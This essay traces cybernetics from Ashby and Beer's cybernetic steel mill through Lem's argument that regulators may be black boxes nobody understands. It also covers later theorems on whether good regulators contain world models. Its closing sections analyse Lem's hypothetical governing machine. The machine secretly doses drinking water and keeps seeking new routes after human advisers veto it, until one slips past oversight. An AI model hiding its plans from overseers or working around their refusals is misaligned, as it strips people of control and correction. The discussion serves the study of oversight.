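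The law concerns only how many responses a regulator has and how they match the disturbances, so it does not require anybody to understand the regulator. Ashby returned to the subject with the engineer Roger Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Conant and Ashby (1970) drew the corollary that a brain that regulates successfully must form models of its surroundings as it learns. "Model" here means that the regulator's states correspond to those of the system it regulates, which does not require understanding. The correspondence may lie in the settings of a million switches, where no person could read it.

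### Beer's exceedingly complex systems

Beer was born in London in 1926, studied philosophy and psychology for a year, and then joined the army, serving in India and later as a psychologist. In 1949 he went to work for Samuel Fox, a Sheffield steel company owned by United Steel, and set up a group for operational research, the use of mathematics to improve practical operations. The field had developed during the Second World War, when scientists calculated, for example, the best pattern for aircraft hunting submarines. Beer read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950 and by his own account thought, "My God, I'm a cybernetician!" By the late 1950s he had more than seventy scientific staff in a building he named Cybor House.

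Beer's first book, *Cybernetics and Management*, came out in 1959. Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994* (2022) lists translations into ten languages, including Russian and Polish. Lem answered Beer in *Summa Technologiae*.

Beer sorted systems by how complicated they are and by whether their behavior is certain or only probable. The historian of science Andrew Pickering reproduces the scheme in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010).

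| | Certain | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | window catch, billiards, layout of a machine shop | tossing a penny, movements of a jellyfish, statistical quality control |
| Complex | digital computer, planetary system, automation | stockholding, conditioned reflexes, industrial profitability |
| Exceedingly complex | none | the economy, the brain, the company |

Beer admitted that the boundaries between the classes are not sharp. He thought science could describe the simple and complex systems, and that operational research was the right tool for stocks and profits. He doubted that anyone would ever fully describe an economy or the brain. He likened a company to a cross between the two, because it isn't alive but has to learn and adapt to survive.

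Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, presents such systems as unknowable in principle, however much data anyone collects. Beer's wording about the economy is more cautious, and the weaker claim is enough for his purpose, because a manager who has to decide this week can't use a complete description that might be possible in a century.

Beer already had a small technique for working with an inadequate description, and said he had used it successfully for ten years. Suppose a model of the steel mill predicts that a job will take 100 hours, and jobs of this kind have lately taken 10 per cent longer than predicted. The forecaster multiplies the prediction by 1.1 and keeps adjusting the multiplier as new results come in. The extra time may come from worn rollers, a slow crane or an arithmetical mistake in the model. The multiplier corrects for all of these together, so nobody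 has to separate them. Beer described this as "black boxing" whatever the analysis had missed.

The technique is good, and forecasters still use versions of it. But it depends on the causes of error changing slowly. If the mill buys a new crane, the multiplier still reflects the old one until enough late corrections have accumulated. Lem had described this kind of delay in his autopilot example.

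### A steel mill in need of a brain

In June 1960 Beer presented a much larger plan at a conference on self-organising systems at the University of Illinois's Allerton Park. American industry was then excited about the automatic factory, where machines would control other machines and move materials between them without human labour. Beer complained that such a factory was not automatic enough. He compared it to a dog with its spinal cord cut below the brain, which keeps its reflexes but can't learn. He argued that a factory like that would not survive the first big change in its market. The few managers left at the top would be a poor substitute for a brain, since they would be in touch with the rest of the factory only now and then.

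Beer proposed to give the factory a brain of three connected machines. The T-machine would take in figures about the factory and its surroundings and find patterns in them, as the senses do. The V-machine would turn decisions into instructions to buy, roll or sell. The U-machine, a homeostat of Ashby's type, would sit between them and keep rearranging itself until the company and its surroundings reached a state that suited both.

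Ashby had supplied the principle that two systems affecting each other come to rest together only in a state where each would rest. If only one can rest, the other keeps changing and usually sets the first moving again. Ashby called this a power of veto. Beer expected the factory's brain and the market to keep vetoing each other's arrangements until both came to rest.

The company was one black box, and Beer meant to control it with another. Nobody would have to know why the U-machine had settled on a certain level of stocks, as long as the company stayed healthy. Human managers would work a level above, watching several such companies and deciding which to encourage and which to let die, a task Beer called eugenics.

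Beer's team tried out parts of this at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a division of United Steel that made steel rods. They organised the mill's figures into nineteen "sensations", from the tons of steel bought to the tons customers requested. Every day, clerks followed fixed rules to calculate twelve measures from these, six for the company and six for its environment, mostly by comparing what should have happened with what did. The results went up on boards in an operations room. Beer plotted a year of them and called the chart the firm's encephalogram, hoping to find rhythms in it like those in a brain. As far as Pickering can tell, nobody followed this up.

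The clerks were already doing the T-machine's job by rule, which showed that a machine could do it. Beer argued that the V-machine must then be possible too, because it was mathematically the T-machine in reverse. He had nothing for the U-machine. The mill's managers still decided what to do, though with better figures from the boards. Because the managers were doing the regulating, the trial could not test whether an unintelligible regulator can run a steel mill.

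Even a working U-machine would have left two questions about the design. First, Beer had not yet decided which quantity it should keep within limits. Profit is the obvious candidate, but a machine that protects this quarter's profit will run a mill differently from one that protects jobs or the furnaces. Somebody has to choose the quantity, and the black box can't. Second, the market's veto would not necessarily protect the mill, because customers are not looking for an arrangement that keeps Templeborough open. They may be satisfied with a competitor, and the whole system would then reach a stable state without the mill.

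Another problem is that a homeostat learns by trial and error. A failed trial on a laboratory bench moves a magnet, but in a steel mill it might mean a month of unsold rods. If a country's economy learned this way, each mistake would cause unemployment.

### Water fleas and iron filings

Ashby's law required the U-machine to have a great deal of variety. Electronic computers were very expensive in 1960, but Beer also objected to them because someone had to draw a blueprint and assemble inert parts to match it. "We have got to design the damn thing", he said at Allerton Park. Nature was already full of systems with enormous variety that adapted by themselves, and he wanted to find one and connect it to the factory.

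Beer also thought it wasteful for computers to produce answers for people to read. He had been working with Gordon Pask, another English cybernetician, who grew metal threads by passing electric current through dishes of chemical solution. Beer suggested that such a dish might do the equivalent of an enormous matrix calculation for ten cents. "The only trouble is you do not know what the answer is", he told the conference. He didn't think this mattered much, because a factory could use the answer without anyone seeing it.

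The case for an opaque regulator holds where results are easy to judge and mistakes do little harm. A gardener, for example, can use compost without understanding its chemistry. But if the dish gives a bad answer, nobody can find the error before it reaches the factory floor, and afterwards nobody can say whether it will happen again.

From the mid-1950s Beer surveyed living things that might serve as regulators, and reported on them in 1962. In the one attempt that worked, he got young children, presumably his own, to solve simultaneous equations by giving them only signals of success and failure, without teaching them the mathematics. He then considered mice, with cheese as the reward, followed by rats, pigeons, bees, ants and termites. He and Pask designed some machines around such animals but built none of them.

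Beer experimented with *Daphnia*, the water flea, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long. He put iron filings into the tank along with dead leaves, and the animals swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnet. Electromagnets were to represent changes in a factory's surroundings. The colony would adapt to the magnetic field, its movements would alter the electrical properties of the tank, and those changes would be the output. But the water gradually filled with tiny permanent magnets, and whatever organisation had begun to form in the colony collapsed.

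Beer next tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that responds to light. A lamp provided the input, and a photocell measured how much light the colony absorbed. The cultures were hard to keep going, and the organisms had what Beer called a "distressing tendency to lie doggo" (stay still). A colleague, Dr Gilbert, suggested using a whole pond, which would be more stable than a single species. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey, including water fleas and a leech, and connected it to lamps and photocells. In 1962 he wrote that he occasionally tinkered with it in the middle of the night.

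If a colony had responded reliably, the next step would have been to train it. In an essay published by Metanexus, Pickering explains that the human manager was to watch the living regulator and somehow reinforce the moves he approved of. Once it performed acceptably, he could withdraw and leave the pond to run the factory. This resembles training an apprentice, except that an apprentice can explain why he did something. The manager can only approve behavior he has seen. Once he is gone, the pond will meet situations that never arose while he was watching, and the arithmetic of large boxes applies to it in full.

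### Why it stopped

The pond never controlled anything. *The Cybernetic Brain* describes the 1962 report as a requiem for the work, and Beer never had even a convincing prototype of the U-machine. Many years later, in a popular book on computing, he recalled that one living computer of the 1950s had spent four hours on an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes at most.

Beer's work on living regulators did not get very far, partly because he lacked money and time. United Steel had paid for the work at Templeborough, which was recognisable operational research. Beer worked on the living regulators in his spare time, and he wrote wistfully of an endowed project that nobody offered. His daughter Vanilla remembers weekend walks to collect pond water. In 1961 he left United Steel to found a consulting firm. Pickering thinks the work also suffered from having no natural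 home, because it combined biology and factory management, which are normally separate professions. He adds that the electronic computer would not have got very far either if only a handful of hobbyists had developed it.

Pickering attributes the scientific side of the failure to the practical difficulty of connecting a factory usefully to any living system of sufficient variety, and sees no objection in principle. Ashby's own theory suggests that the difficulty goes deeper. He had shown that a regulator can do no more than its channel of communication allows. A pond may have more states than anyone could count, but if it acts on the factory through one photocell with a hundred distinguishable readings, it can give the factory only a hundred different responses, or less than seven bits at a time. To use more of the pond's variety, Beer would have needed many more sensors and a way to make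 the differences between their readings affect steel production. This would have required much of the design work he wanted to avoid.

A pond also regulates itself in ways that preserve it, so its adaptation to a change in the light does not help control a rolling mill. Beer proposed linking the two so that trouble at the mill would disturb the pond until the pond changed its behaviour. But a tank in which everything has died is also stable, and signals from the mill can no longer disturb it.

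Pickering says that Beer did, in one sense, believe his local pond was cleverer than he was. Living things solve problems of adaptation that people couldn't solve by thinking. Lem had made the same point in *Dialogues* with his example of a body that has no automatic reactions. This is a strong argument for leaving some regulation to processes nobody directs, but a weaker one for handing a company to a new process of that kind. Human bodies come from a very long line of ancestors whose regulation worked, while the pond life had been in Beer's tank for about a year.

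Beer kept the plan of the cybernetic factory but gave up trying to run it without human managers. He put them where the pond would have gone, and they received information through channels he modelled on the nervous system. He later called this design the Viable System Model, and in 1971 he took it to Chile.

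## Lem's argument that nobody would understand the regulator, 1964

*Summa Technologiae* came out in Polish in 1964, seven years after *Dialogues*, and in Joanna Zylinska's English translation in 2013. Lem made his case about regulators in the chapter "Intelectronics", a word he formed from "intelligence" and "electronics". By then he knew the work of Ashby and Beer. He expected technology generally to use regulators that nobody could explain, like the one Beer had wanted for a single steel mill.

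Lem argues that science will outgrow its supply of scientists, so machines will have to help. Only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, he says, and a plan written in advance limits what a machine can do. He concludes that engineers will have to build such regulators without a plan, as nature built brains, and that nobody will know how they work.

### Science runs out of people

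Lem treats science as a channel of limited capacity that brings a civilisation information about the world. The number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century and stood at about 100,000. He expected a million by the year 2000 if the pace held. At that rate there would be only about 530,000, because a tenfold increase takes fifty years. The error matters little, since his main concern is the supply of people. Each discovery raises new questions, which call for more scientists, who make more discoveries. Lem calculated that this positive feedback would require every inhabitant of the Earth to be a scientist within about fifty years. He expected growth to slow somewhere between 1994 and 2034, and called the limit the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

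According to Lem, each scientist was already making fewer discoveries. The number of scientists doubled every ten years, while the number of discoveries doubled every thirty. Over thirty years, eight times as many scientists would therefore make only twice as many discoveries, or a quarter as many each.

Lem thought governments would choose badly if they responded by picking which research to keep, because nobody knows in advance what will prove useful. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys every ticket gets every prize, but someone who buys half might get none, although the chance of this is less than one in 10³⁰⁰ if the tickets are bought at random. The comparison works better if the winning tickets are grouped in a few blocks, as related discoveries are, because a country that drops the wrong field then loses all the discoveries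 in it.

Machines that did the work of ordinary scientists would only delay the barrier, because people can't keep adding them forever. Lem had more hope for machines that outdo the human brain, or for some way of drawing information from nature without passing it through any brain. He thought that without cybernetics a civilisation could neither overcome the barrier nor find a tolerable way to live with it.

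This explains why people would want such machines, but not why the machines would be incomprehensible. A research machine could publish measurements and proofs for people to check. But the barrier makes checking harder, since a civilisation short of scientists has few to spare for studying its machines.

### A machine cleverer than its builder

Ashby had proposed an intelligence amplifier, which would multiply a person's intelligence as a digger multiplies strength. Lem estimates that an amplifier that multiplied intelligence as much as existing machines multiply strength would have an intelligence quotient of 10,000. The number means nothing, because intelligence tests rank people against each other, and someone who scores 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 100. Lem compares building the amplifier to lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's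 feet, because if the builder prepares a complete plan of action for the machine, that plan already limits its intelligence.

His solution is to do without the plan. He imagines telling an engineer about a device with eight trillion parts and its own power supply, built by a formula that fits into a few thousandths of a millimetre. The engineer says this is impossible, but Lem is describing a human being and the head of a sperm cell. (The sperm carries only half of the genetic instructions, and the egg supplies the rest.)

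Lem also gives an example closer to engineering, an aquarium of ciliates, which are single-celled animals that swim by beating tiny hairs. They swallow powdered iron with their food and respond to a magnet. He is presumably describing Beer's experiment, which used water fleas rather than single-celled animals. Lem argues that nobody could draw the construction diagram of even one ciliate, yet somebody had made a larger system out of them. He admits that such trials had led to no breakthrough. They show that people can assemble a system from parts they don't understand, but not that the system will regulate anything.

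Lem's best-known example is a man who wants to cross a ditch. A conventional engineer would measure gravity and the strength of his muscles and work out every movement before jumping. A cybernetician just jumps, and if he lands on the other side, he has solved the problem. His brain did the necessary mathematics, but he can't write it down, because the parts of the brain that guide a jump are different from those that handle symbols. Lem wants the amplifier to work this way, without putting anything into words or formulas. Nobody will know how it works, but people will get "the only thing that is of importance to us: results".

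The claim that a plan limits the machine was already doubtful when Lem wrote. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play draughts better than the person who had written its program. Lem's limit applies to a plan that lists the machine's answers in advance, but not to one like Samuel's, which specified how the program should learn from its games and left open what it would learn. A machine can also outplay its builder and still be intelligible to him. Samuel's program judged a position by adding up features of the board, each with a weight that he could print out and inspect.

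### From the hammer to the black box

Lem introduces the black box with a short history of tools. People who used a hammer or a bow understood both what it did and how it was made. The division of labour then separated the people who operate a device, the people who use it and the people who understand its design. No living person understands every device in use, but Lem says that society as a whole does, because one engineer knows what another doesn't. Cybernetics would produce devices that people don't understand even collectively.

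People can pool their understanding of a device when they can divide it into parts that make sense separately. An airliner has more parts than anyone could keep in mind, but one team can understand the engines and another the wings, and they can agree on how the two fit together. A colony of ciliates can't be divided this way, because nobody gave its members separate jobs. The lack of such divisions, more than its size, therefore puts a machine beyond the understanding of a whole society. Lem doesn't make this point, but his history of tools depends on it.

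He then tells a fable in which someone asks a centipede how it knows which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. The centipede, which had always walked without knowing how, thinks about the question, finds that it can no longer walk, and starves. Lem says that people likewise use their brains without knowing how they work. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could think, but understanding how thinking works would have given them no advantage.

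The jumper and the centipede show that a regulator can work without a description of itself, but not that nobody else could produce one. A zoologist with a film camera can find out the order in which a centipede moves its legs without making it stop walking.

Lem tries to establish a stronger claim with an argument about algorithms, step-by-step procedures that anyone can repeat. He says an engineer creates a bridge twice, once on paper and once in reality, and the paper version lets people follow every stage. In his view, society, the brain and the very large black boxes of the future have no algorithm, because they may behave differently when the same situation recurs.

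But a machine can behave differently in the same situation and still follow a known procedure. Samuel's program might lose from a certain position one day and win from it the next, because it had changed its weights in between by a rule Samuel wrote. People can also have the whole procedure and not understand it, as they now find with trained neural networks. So Lem's argument about algorithms does not prove that anything is incomprehensible.

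He also wavers on whether understanding the black box is impossible or just unnecessary. When he introduces it, he writes that its designer will not know the mathematical function that links inputs to outputs, mainly because "it will not be necessary". A little later he says of very complex systems that "it is not possible to gain such knowledge", and he repeats this about a machine that rules an economy.

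The difference matters to the minister who has to sign the order closing the steelworks. If nobody has studied the machine because nobody had to, the government chose to save money and could still pay for a study, but that would not help if nobody can understand the machine. Lem's examples support only the milder claim, that nobody has studied it. Even then, the minister would have to decide before anyone could finish studying millions of adjustments.

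### From complexity to incomprehensibility

Lem's claim that only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which does not settle whether anyone can understand the regulator. A heating valve, for example, can have a million settings and still follow a one-line rule, opening in proportion to the cold. An automatic telephone exchange with ten thousand subscribers can connect nearly fifty million different pairs, but technicians understand it because it repeats a few small circuits.

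To get from variety to a regulator that nobody understands, Lem needs three more premises: that human comprehension is limited, that no simpler description of the regulator would be good enough, and that people can build it without understanding it. He had already argued for the first in *Dialogues*, where he said that a brain can hold only so many ideas at once, but the other two are harder to defend.

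A counting argument gives Lem some support on whether a regulator can be described more simply. If a regulator answers each of a thousand different disturbances with yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules it could follow. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ descriptions of at most 900 binary digits, so they cover less than one rule in 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹). Nearly all the rules therefore need a description almost as long as the full list of answers.

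But a regulator has to suit an economy, so nobody would pick one at random from all the possible ones. Economies have regularities, such as people buying less of most things when the price goes up, so a short rule might regulate quite well even if a very long one did better. How much better depends on the economy. It can't be worked out from Ashby's law, and Lem offers no evidence about it. A government that refused every machine its officials can't understand would lose little if the difference is small, but would lose jobs and output if it is large.

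Lem himself raises an objection to building without understanding. Nature took billions of years of trial and error to produce brains, and he thinks engineers would need at least hundreds of thousands of years to repeat this. He replies that he doesn't know how they will manage it, and that they should look everywhere, from living cells to the physics of solids. Since brains exist, engineers at least know that the problem has a solution, and he declares them "halfway there". This is far too optimistic, because people can know that something exists without knowing how to make it. Ashby's homeostat was better evidence, since it had found its own wiring, but it had only four units.

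### Must a good regulator be a model?

Six years after Lem's book, Conant and Ashby published a theorem that seemed to make black boxes less mysterious. If every good regulator is a model of the system it regulates, then a machine that runs an economy well must contain something like a model of that economy, and people who know the economy might be able to find the model and read it. But nobody would have to design the model first. Conant and Ashby thought that a model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", which fits Lem's idea of building without a plan.

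In their proof, a regulator answers each state of a system with a response, and the two together produce an outcome. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the fraction of the time that outcome z occurs. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a room is comfortable if the heater is on when it is cold and off when it is mild. A thermostat that always gets this right produces only one outcome, a comfortable room, so the entropy is zero. If it leaves the heater off on a random half of the cold days, the room is chilly a quarter of the time, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits.

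The proof extends this example. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by giving one of those responses more often, so it was not the best possible regulator. A best regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response in the same state. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because it has this fixed rule.

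A model in this sense is far less than a map. If one response suits every state, a switch jammed in that position also counts as a model. Outcomes can also be steady, and so have low entropy, without being good, as when a shop never has bread. Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators might do equally well without being models, and called them "unnecessarily complex". A box that nobody planned might easily be one of these regulators.

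Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He noted that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a device that merely copies the state to its output counts as a model. He removed that assumption, but the theorem then showed only that the best regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state as well as its information allows, though it might work quite differently inside.

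Wentworth then proved a theorem about when a regulator really must store a model. The regulator's memory is like a note that a day nurse leaves for the night nurse. The day nurse doesn't know what emergency will come and wants to write as little as possible, but the night nurse must do as well as anyone could with the day's information. Suppose also that the possible emergencies are varied enough that any difference in the patient's likely condition would change the right treatment in at least one of them. The note must then contain exactly what the day's observations imply about the patient's condition, expressed as probabilities.

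This both weakens and supports Lem's case. A regulator that has to cope with many unforeseen situations on limited memory would contain real knowledge of the economy, so people who studied it would have something to find. But Wentworth's theorem does not specify how the regulator records that knowledge, so they might not be able to read it. The night nurse could likewise write an excellent description of the patient in a shorthand that nobody else at the hospital could read.

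Researchers still disagree about the original theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the proof to cases where the same state and response can lead to different outcomes, as they often do in an economy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the premises of the 1970 paper are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. In November 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism* still relied on the theorem for the claim that regulation requires an internal model.

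### Reading a model from outside

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. Suppose an observer knows a set of pairs of machine and world states from which nothing ever goes wrong. For each machine state, the observer can list the world states paired with it and treat that list as the machine's belief about the world. Virgo and colleagues showed that these beliefs change consistently as new information arrives, like those of a person who reasons correctly but may forget things. Under this definition, even a doorstop has a model, consisting of one belief that never changes.

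The result does little to explain how Lem's black box works, because the beliefs belong to the observer's description as much as to the machine. To write them down, the observer must already know how both the machine and the economy behave, and the minister does not.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that anyone can recover a world model from a machine's choices alone, provided that the machine is good at reaching many different goals and that some of those goals take many steps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous. Richens, Abel and colleagues use it for a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

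Suppose an economist wants to know how often a cut in credit leads to layoffs. The machine must press a button marked "few" or "many" and then cut credit a hundred times. It reaches the goal the economist has given it if it pressed "few" and layoffs follow thirty or fewer of the cuts, or if it pressed "many" and layoffs follow more than thirty. To do well, the machine has to press the button for the likelier result. The economist repeats the test with other numbers in place of thirty, and the number at which the machine changes buttons gives an estimate of the probability.

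Let P be the true probability, P̂ the estimate, n the largest number of steps in a goal that the machine can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible machine. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a machine that never does worse than the best possible one (δ = 0), the largest possible errors are as follows.

| True probability | n = 101 | n = 1,001 | n = 10,001 |
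|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.65 points |
| 1% | 1.4 points | 0.44 points | 0.14 points |

With goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate for an event with a one per cent chance could be zero. Richens and colleagues note that a machine with limited foresight or some failures need not learn about rare events. Severe slumps are rare events. They also proved that a machine whose goals cover only the next step needs no world model, and that nobody can recover one from its choices. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate tables even from machines that failed completely at some goals.

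If a method like this worked on a governing machine, Lem's conclusion would be somewhat weaker. The minister could find out what the machine's behaviour implies about the effects of closing a steelworks, even if nobody could follow its inner workings. But the proof assumes that the machine observes everything, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. A closed steelworks may never reopen, and Lem had argued in *Dialogues* that people who remember one slump behave differently in the next. The method also needs a machine that can be given the questioner's goals, and a regulator built to keep prices steady may not be able to take on another goal.

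The table could be too large to read. It has 2,000 entries for the simulated world, but an economy described by sixty yes-or-no facts would need more than 10³⁶ entries for each possible action. The table would also not show how the machine reached its decision, because Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is present in the machine's behaviour and make no claim about how the machine uses it.

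Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to machines that act partly at random and observe only part of the world. The extension requires the machine's goals to be about the real state of the world. A machine whose goals concern only its observations can succeed without modelling what lies behind them. If a government tells its machine to keep reported unemployment below four per cent, the machine has to model the reports but not the jobs.

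*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that a machine with only its own past observations and actions to go on must hold any knowledge of the world in its memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that such a machine needs memory that supports predictions to perform well even on average. He also showed a limit on what people can learn from a recovered table. The table can give the chance of a slump if the minister closes the steelworks, but in general it cannot show whether last year's slump would have happened without last year's order. Suppose half of all patients recover with a pill and half recover without it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, and the percentages would be the same. Judging one of the machine's past decisions would therefore require more information than the table contains.

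Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that a machine must distinguish between situations its tasks never test. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *World Models in Pieces*. They proved that a machine following a fixed rule based only on the current state will fall badly short on some sufficiently long goal unless it is optimal. They therefore certify the machine's model one transition at a time, and show that outside the certified parts, any model drawn from its behaviour must differ from the real world.

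Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the machine's choices agree with it. Somebody must already know how likely a steelworks closure is to prevent a slump before certifying that the machine has it right. Economists could use such a test to catch the machine's mistakes only in the parts of the economy they understand, and the government wanted a machine for the parts they don't.

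## Lem's case against handing society to the machine, 1964

People can have good reason to use a regulator they don't understand, as they do with lifts and their own livers. Lem therefore needed a separate argument against giving the black box power over society. He makes it in three short sections of *Summa Technologiae*, directly after the one on the black box, starting with Beer's steel mill.

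### The steel mill and its owners

Lem wrongly calls Beer, who was British, one of the American pioneers of cybernetics in large capitalist firms, but he gets the design of the mill's artificial brain roughly right.

Lem reports that some experts said the design lacked "religion". He was probably thinking of the 1960 conference at Allerton Park. Hancock's *Spontaneity and Control* (2024), a study of Beer and Hayek, quotes a doctor in the audience who told Beer, "Your brain, it seems, has no religion," and asked whether it wanted to be good or evil.

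Beer had modelled the mill on a living organism, whose only standard is survival. Biologists don't blame a predator for being hungry, but Lem asks whether a steel mill may devour its competitors, and whether it should maximise output or profit. He also asks whether the mill should turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stops needing steel, and why it should choose plastics. The standard of survival can't settle these questions, because the mill might survive in several ways that would suit different people.

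Beer proposed placing a board of owners above the brain to take the general decisions and leave the brain to carry them out. Lem thinks this gives up the idea of a self-governing organism and still leaves moral decisions to the brain, which will dismiss workers or cut their pay whenever the best organisation of the mill requires it. Suppose the board tells the brain only to keep the mill solvent, and steel prices fall. The brain can save the same sum by dismissing two hundred people, lowering everyone's wages or spending less on maintaining the furnaces. It then decides who bears the loss without the board having voted on the matter.

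The owners could add rules, and the state could write labour law into every producer's box. Lem expects this to protect the workers but perhaps to shift the harm to competitors or to steelworks abroad. He also says that a box designed to protect only the mill is a completely different device from one designed to protect workers and rivals as well, and that the first will produce more efficiently. In an open market, a mill using the second might then close.

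Lem next imagines many companies with such boxes, all struggling to survive. If each box needs a human manager's approval before it bankrupts a rival, it no longer regulates itself. The manager can't get much help from it, because a black box gives no information about the social consequences of each step. If the boxes act alone, they will affect people's lives in ways their makers never planned. One of them might wreck a country's economy by doing its job so well that it bankrupts all its competitors.

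Lem makes this choice look starker than it is. A box could handle thousands of routine adjustments and refer a few grave ones to a person, just as a foreman reorders coal without asking the board but does not sell the mill. But somebody has to specify which ones are grave. A rule such as "ask before dismissing more than fifty people" is easy to apply, but it would miss a price cut that closes a mill in another town two years later. Lem's objection is that the box does not detect when it is doing harm, or to whom.

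### A box above the boxes

The natural remedy is to set a more powerful black box over the producers' boxes. Officially, it would govern only those boxes, not people. Lem calls rule by such a machine electrocracy, and he named the second of the three sections after its dangers ("Niebezpieczeństwa elektrokracji" in the Polish text of Lem's *Summa technologiae* (2019)). The machine's program serves as legislation, making the lower boxes obey labour law, treat competitors fairly and help end unemployment.

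Lem says this is possible in theory, but with a number of "inconveniences". Nobody can build a machine that can run an economy from the start, so it might lead the country through several terrible crises while it learned. It might also report that its instructions conflict. For example, a government can't automate its factories and reduce unemployment at the same time unless it also takes many other measures, such as paying to retrain the workers who lose their jobs. A government could make good use of that warning without giving the machine any power.

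Lem then supposes that, after much misery, the machine has learned far more than all the economists of capitalism put together. It still acts on partial knowledge, as every regulator does, and it may try to prevent some future disturbance in a way that shocks even its designers. Both of his examples concern the birth rate.

### A contraceptive in the water

The economy has finally settled down. The forecasting part of the machine calculates that the population is growing faster than the means to provide for it, so the standard of living will begin to fall, perhaps next year or in thirty years. Meanwhile, the machine receives information about a chemical that does no harm to health but leaves a woman who takes it regularly able to conceive on only a few days a year. The machine decides to put tiny doses into the whole country's drinking water.

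The plan works only if it stays secret. If people found out, many would drink from rivers or wells, and the birth rate would rise again. The machine can disclose the plan and meet resistance, or conceal it and preserve the equilibrium for the common good. Lem calls rule by such hidden measures cryptocracy.

This requires no malice. A measure that people can dodge works better when they don't know about it, and human governments act on the same reasoning. A finance minister about to devalue the currency will usually deny it until the last moment, because an announcement would make everyone sell. Dubarle had recognized in 1948 that a government that steers by predicting what people will do gains from their ignorance.

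Lem adds two safeguards. The machine is programmed to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body can stop any of them, as a safety brake. The advisers read about the plan for the water and stop it.

### The safety brake

The advisers can block this proposal because anyone can see what is wrong with secretly medicating a nation. In the great majority of cases, though, Lem expects that they will not know whether to intervene. If they rarely do, harmful measures will get through, but if they intervene often, the machine will no longer really regulate anything, and Lem thinks society will fall into chaos.

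Some invented figures show how awkward this is. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 measures a year, of which ten are harmful.

| What the advisers stop | Harmful measures stopped (of 10) | Harmless measures stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Only obvious dangers | 2 | 10 |
| Anything that looks doubtful | 6 | 100 |
| Anything they can't follow | 9 | 500 |

The strictest advisers block half of the machine's work and still let one harmful measure through. Advisers who become bolder or more cautious only move up or down the table. To do better in both columns, they would have to get better at telling harmful measures from harmless ones, which requires the understanding that Lem says nobody has.

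It is also unclear whose interests the advisers represent. Lem uses the United States as an example, comparing President Kennedy to the machine and Congress to the advisory body that restrains it. He says such a body would block free health care and pensions. Kennedy's plan to insure old people against hospital bills failed in the Senate in 1962, but Congress passed hospital insurance for the old in 1965, a year after Lem's book came out. Lem is wrong about pensions, which the federal government had provided since the 1930s. Even so, his example shows that advisers who can block measures have the power to govern, and people who benefit from present arrangements would want seats among them.

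The machine also learns from refusals. Lem expects that after one, two or three of them it will look for another way to the same result. It may encourage people to marry late, or make small families profitable. If that fails, it will try something more roundabout. Suppose the advisers stop each attempt with a probability of 90 per cent, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

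1 − 0.9ⁿ

The machine needs the advisers to fail only once, and the chance of that is 10 per cent over one attempt, 27 per cent over three and 65 per cent over ten.

Ashby's principle of mutual veto, which Beer had wanted to use in the steel mill, suggests that the real odds are worse. The machine's condition for stopping is that births fall, and the advisers' is that they see nothing to object to. They may see nothing because a measure is harmless or because its harm is too well hidden. A machine that keeps trying measures until the objections stop will find both kinds, without intending to deceive.

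In *God & Golem, Inc.*, also published in 1964, Wiener reached a similar view of fail-safe devices. Engineers can sensibly design a pump to fail by emptying itself rather than exploding, because they understand both possibilities in advance. Such devices are of very little value against a danger nobody has recognised. Wiener would not have wanted to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over when a tree came up. The handle is useful to someone who can recognise a tree, but Lem's advisers would often not know that there was a danger to avoid.

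### The tooth-decay medicine

In the other example, everybody follows the rules. A medicine that prevents tooth decay also causes a genetic mutation, which does nothing by itself. Another drug, which has been on sale for some time, prevents baldness in men and causes a different mutation, also harmless alone. When one person has both mutated genes, they reduce fertility.

The machine has no information about genes. It searches millions of social statistics for connections and finds that population growth falls where people use the tooth medicine. It reports this to the advisory body, as its program requires. The scientists there test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals are not also given a baldness medicine, so they allow the measure. The machine promotes the tooth medicine by every means it has, and over the generations the genes spread, occur together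 more often, and lower the birth rate.

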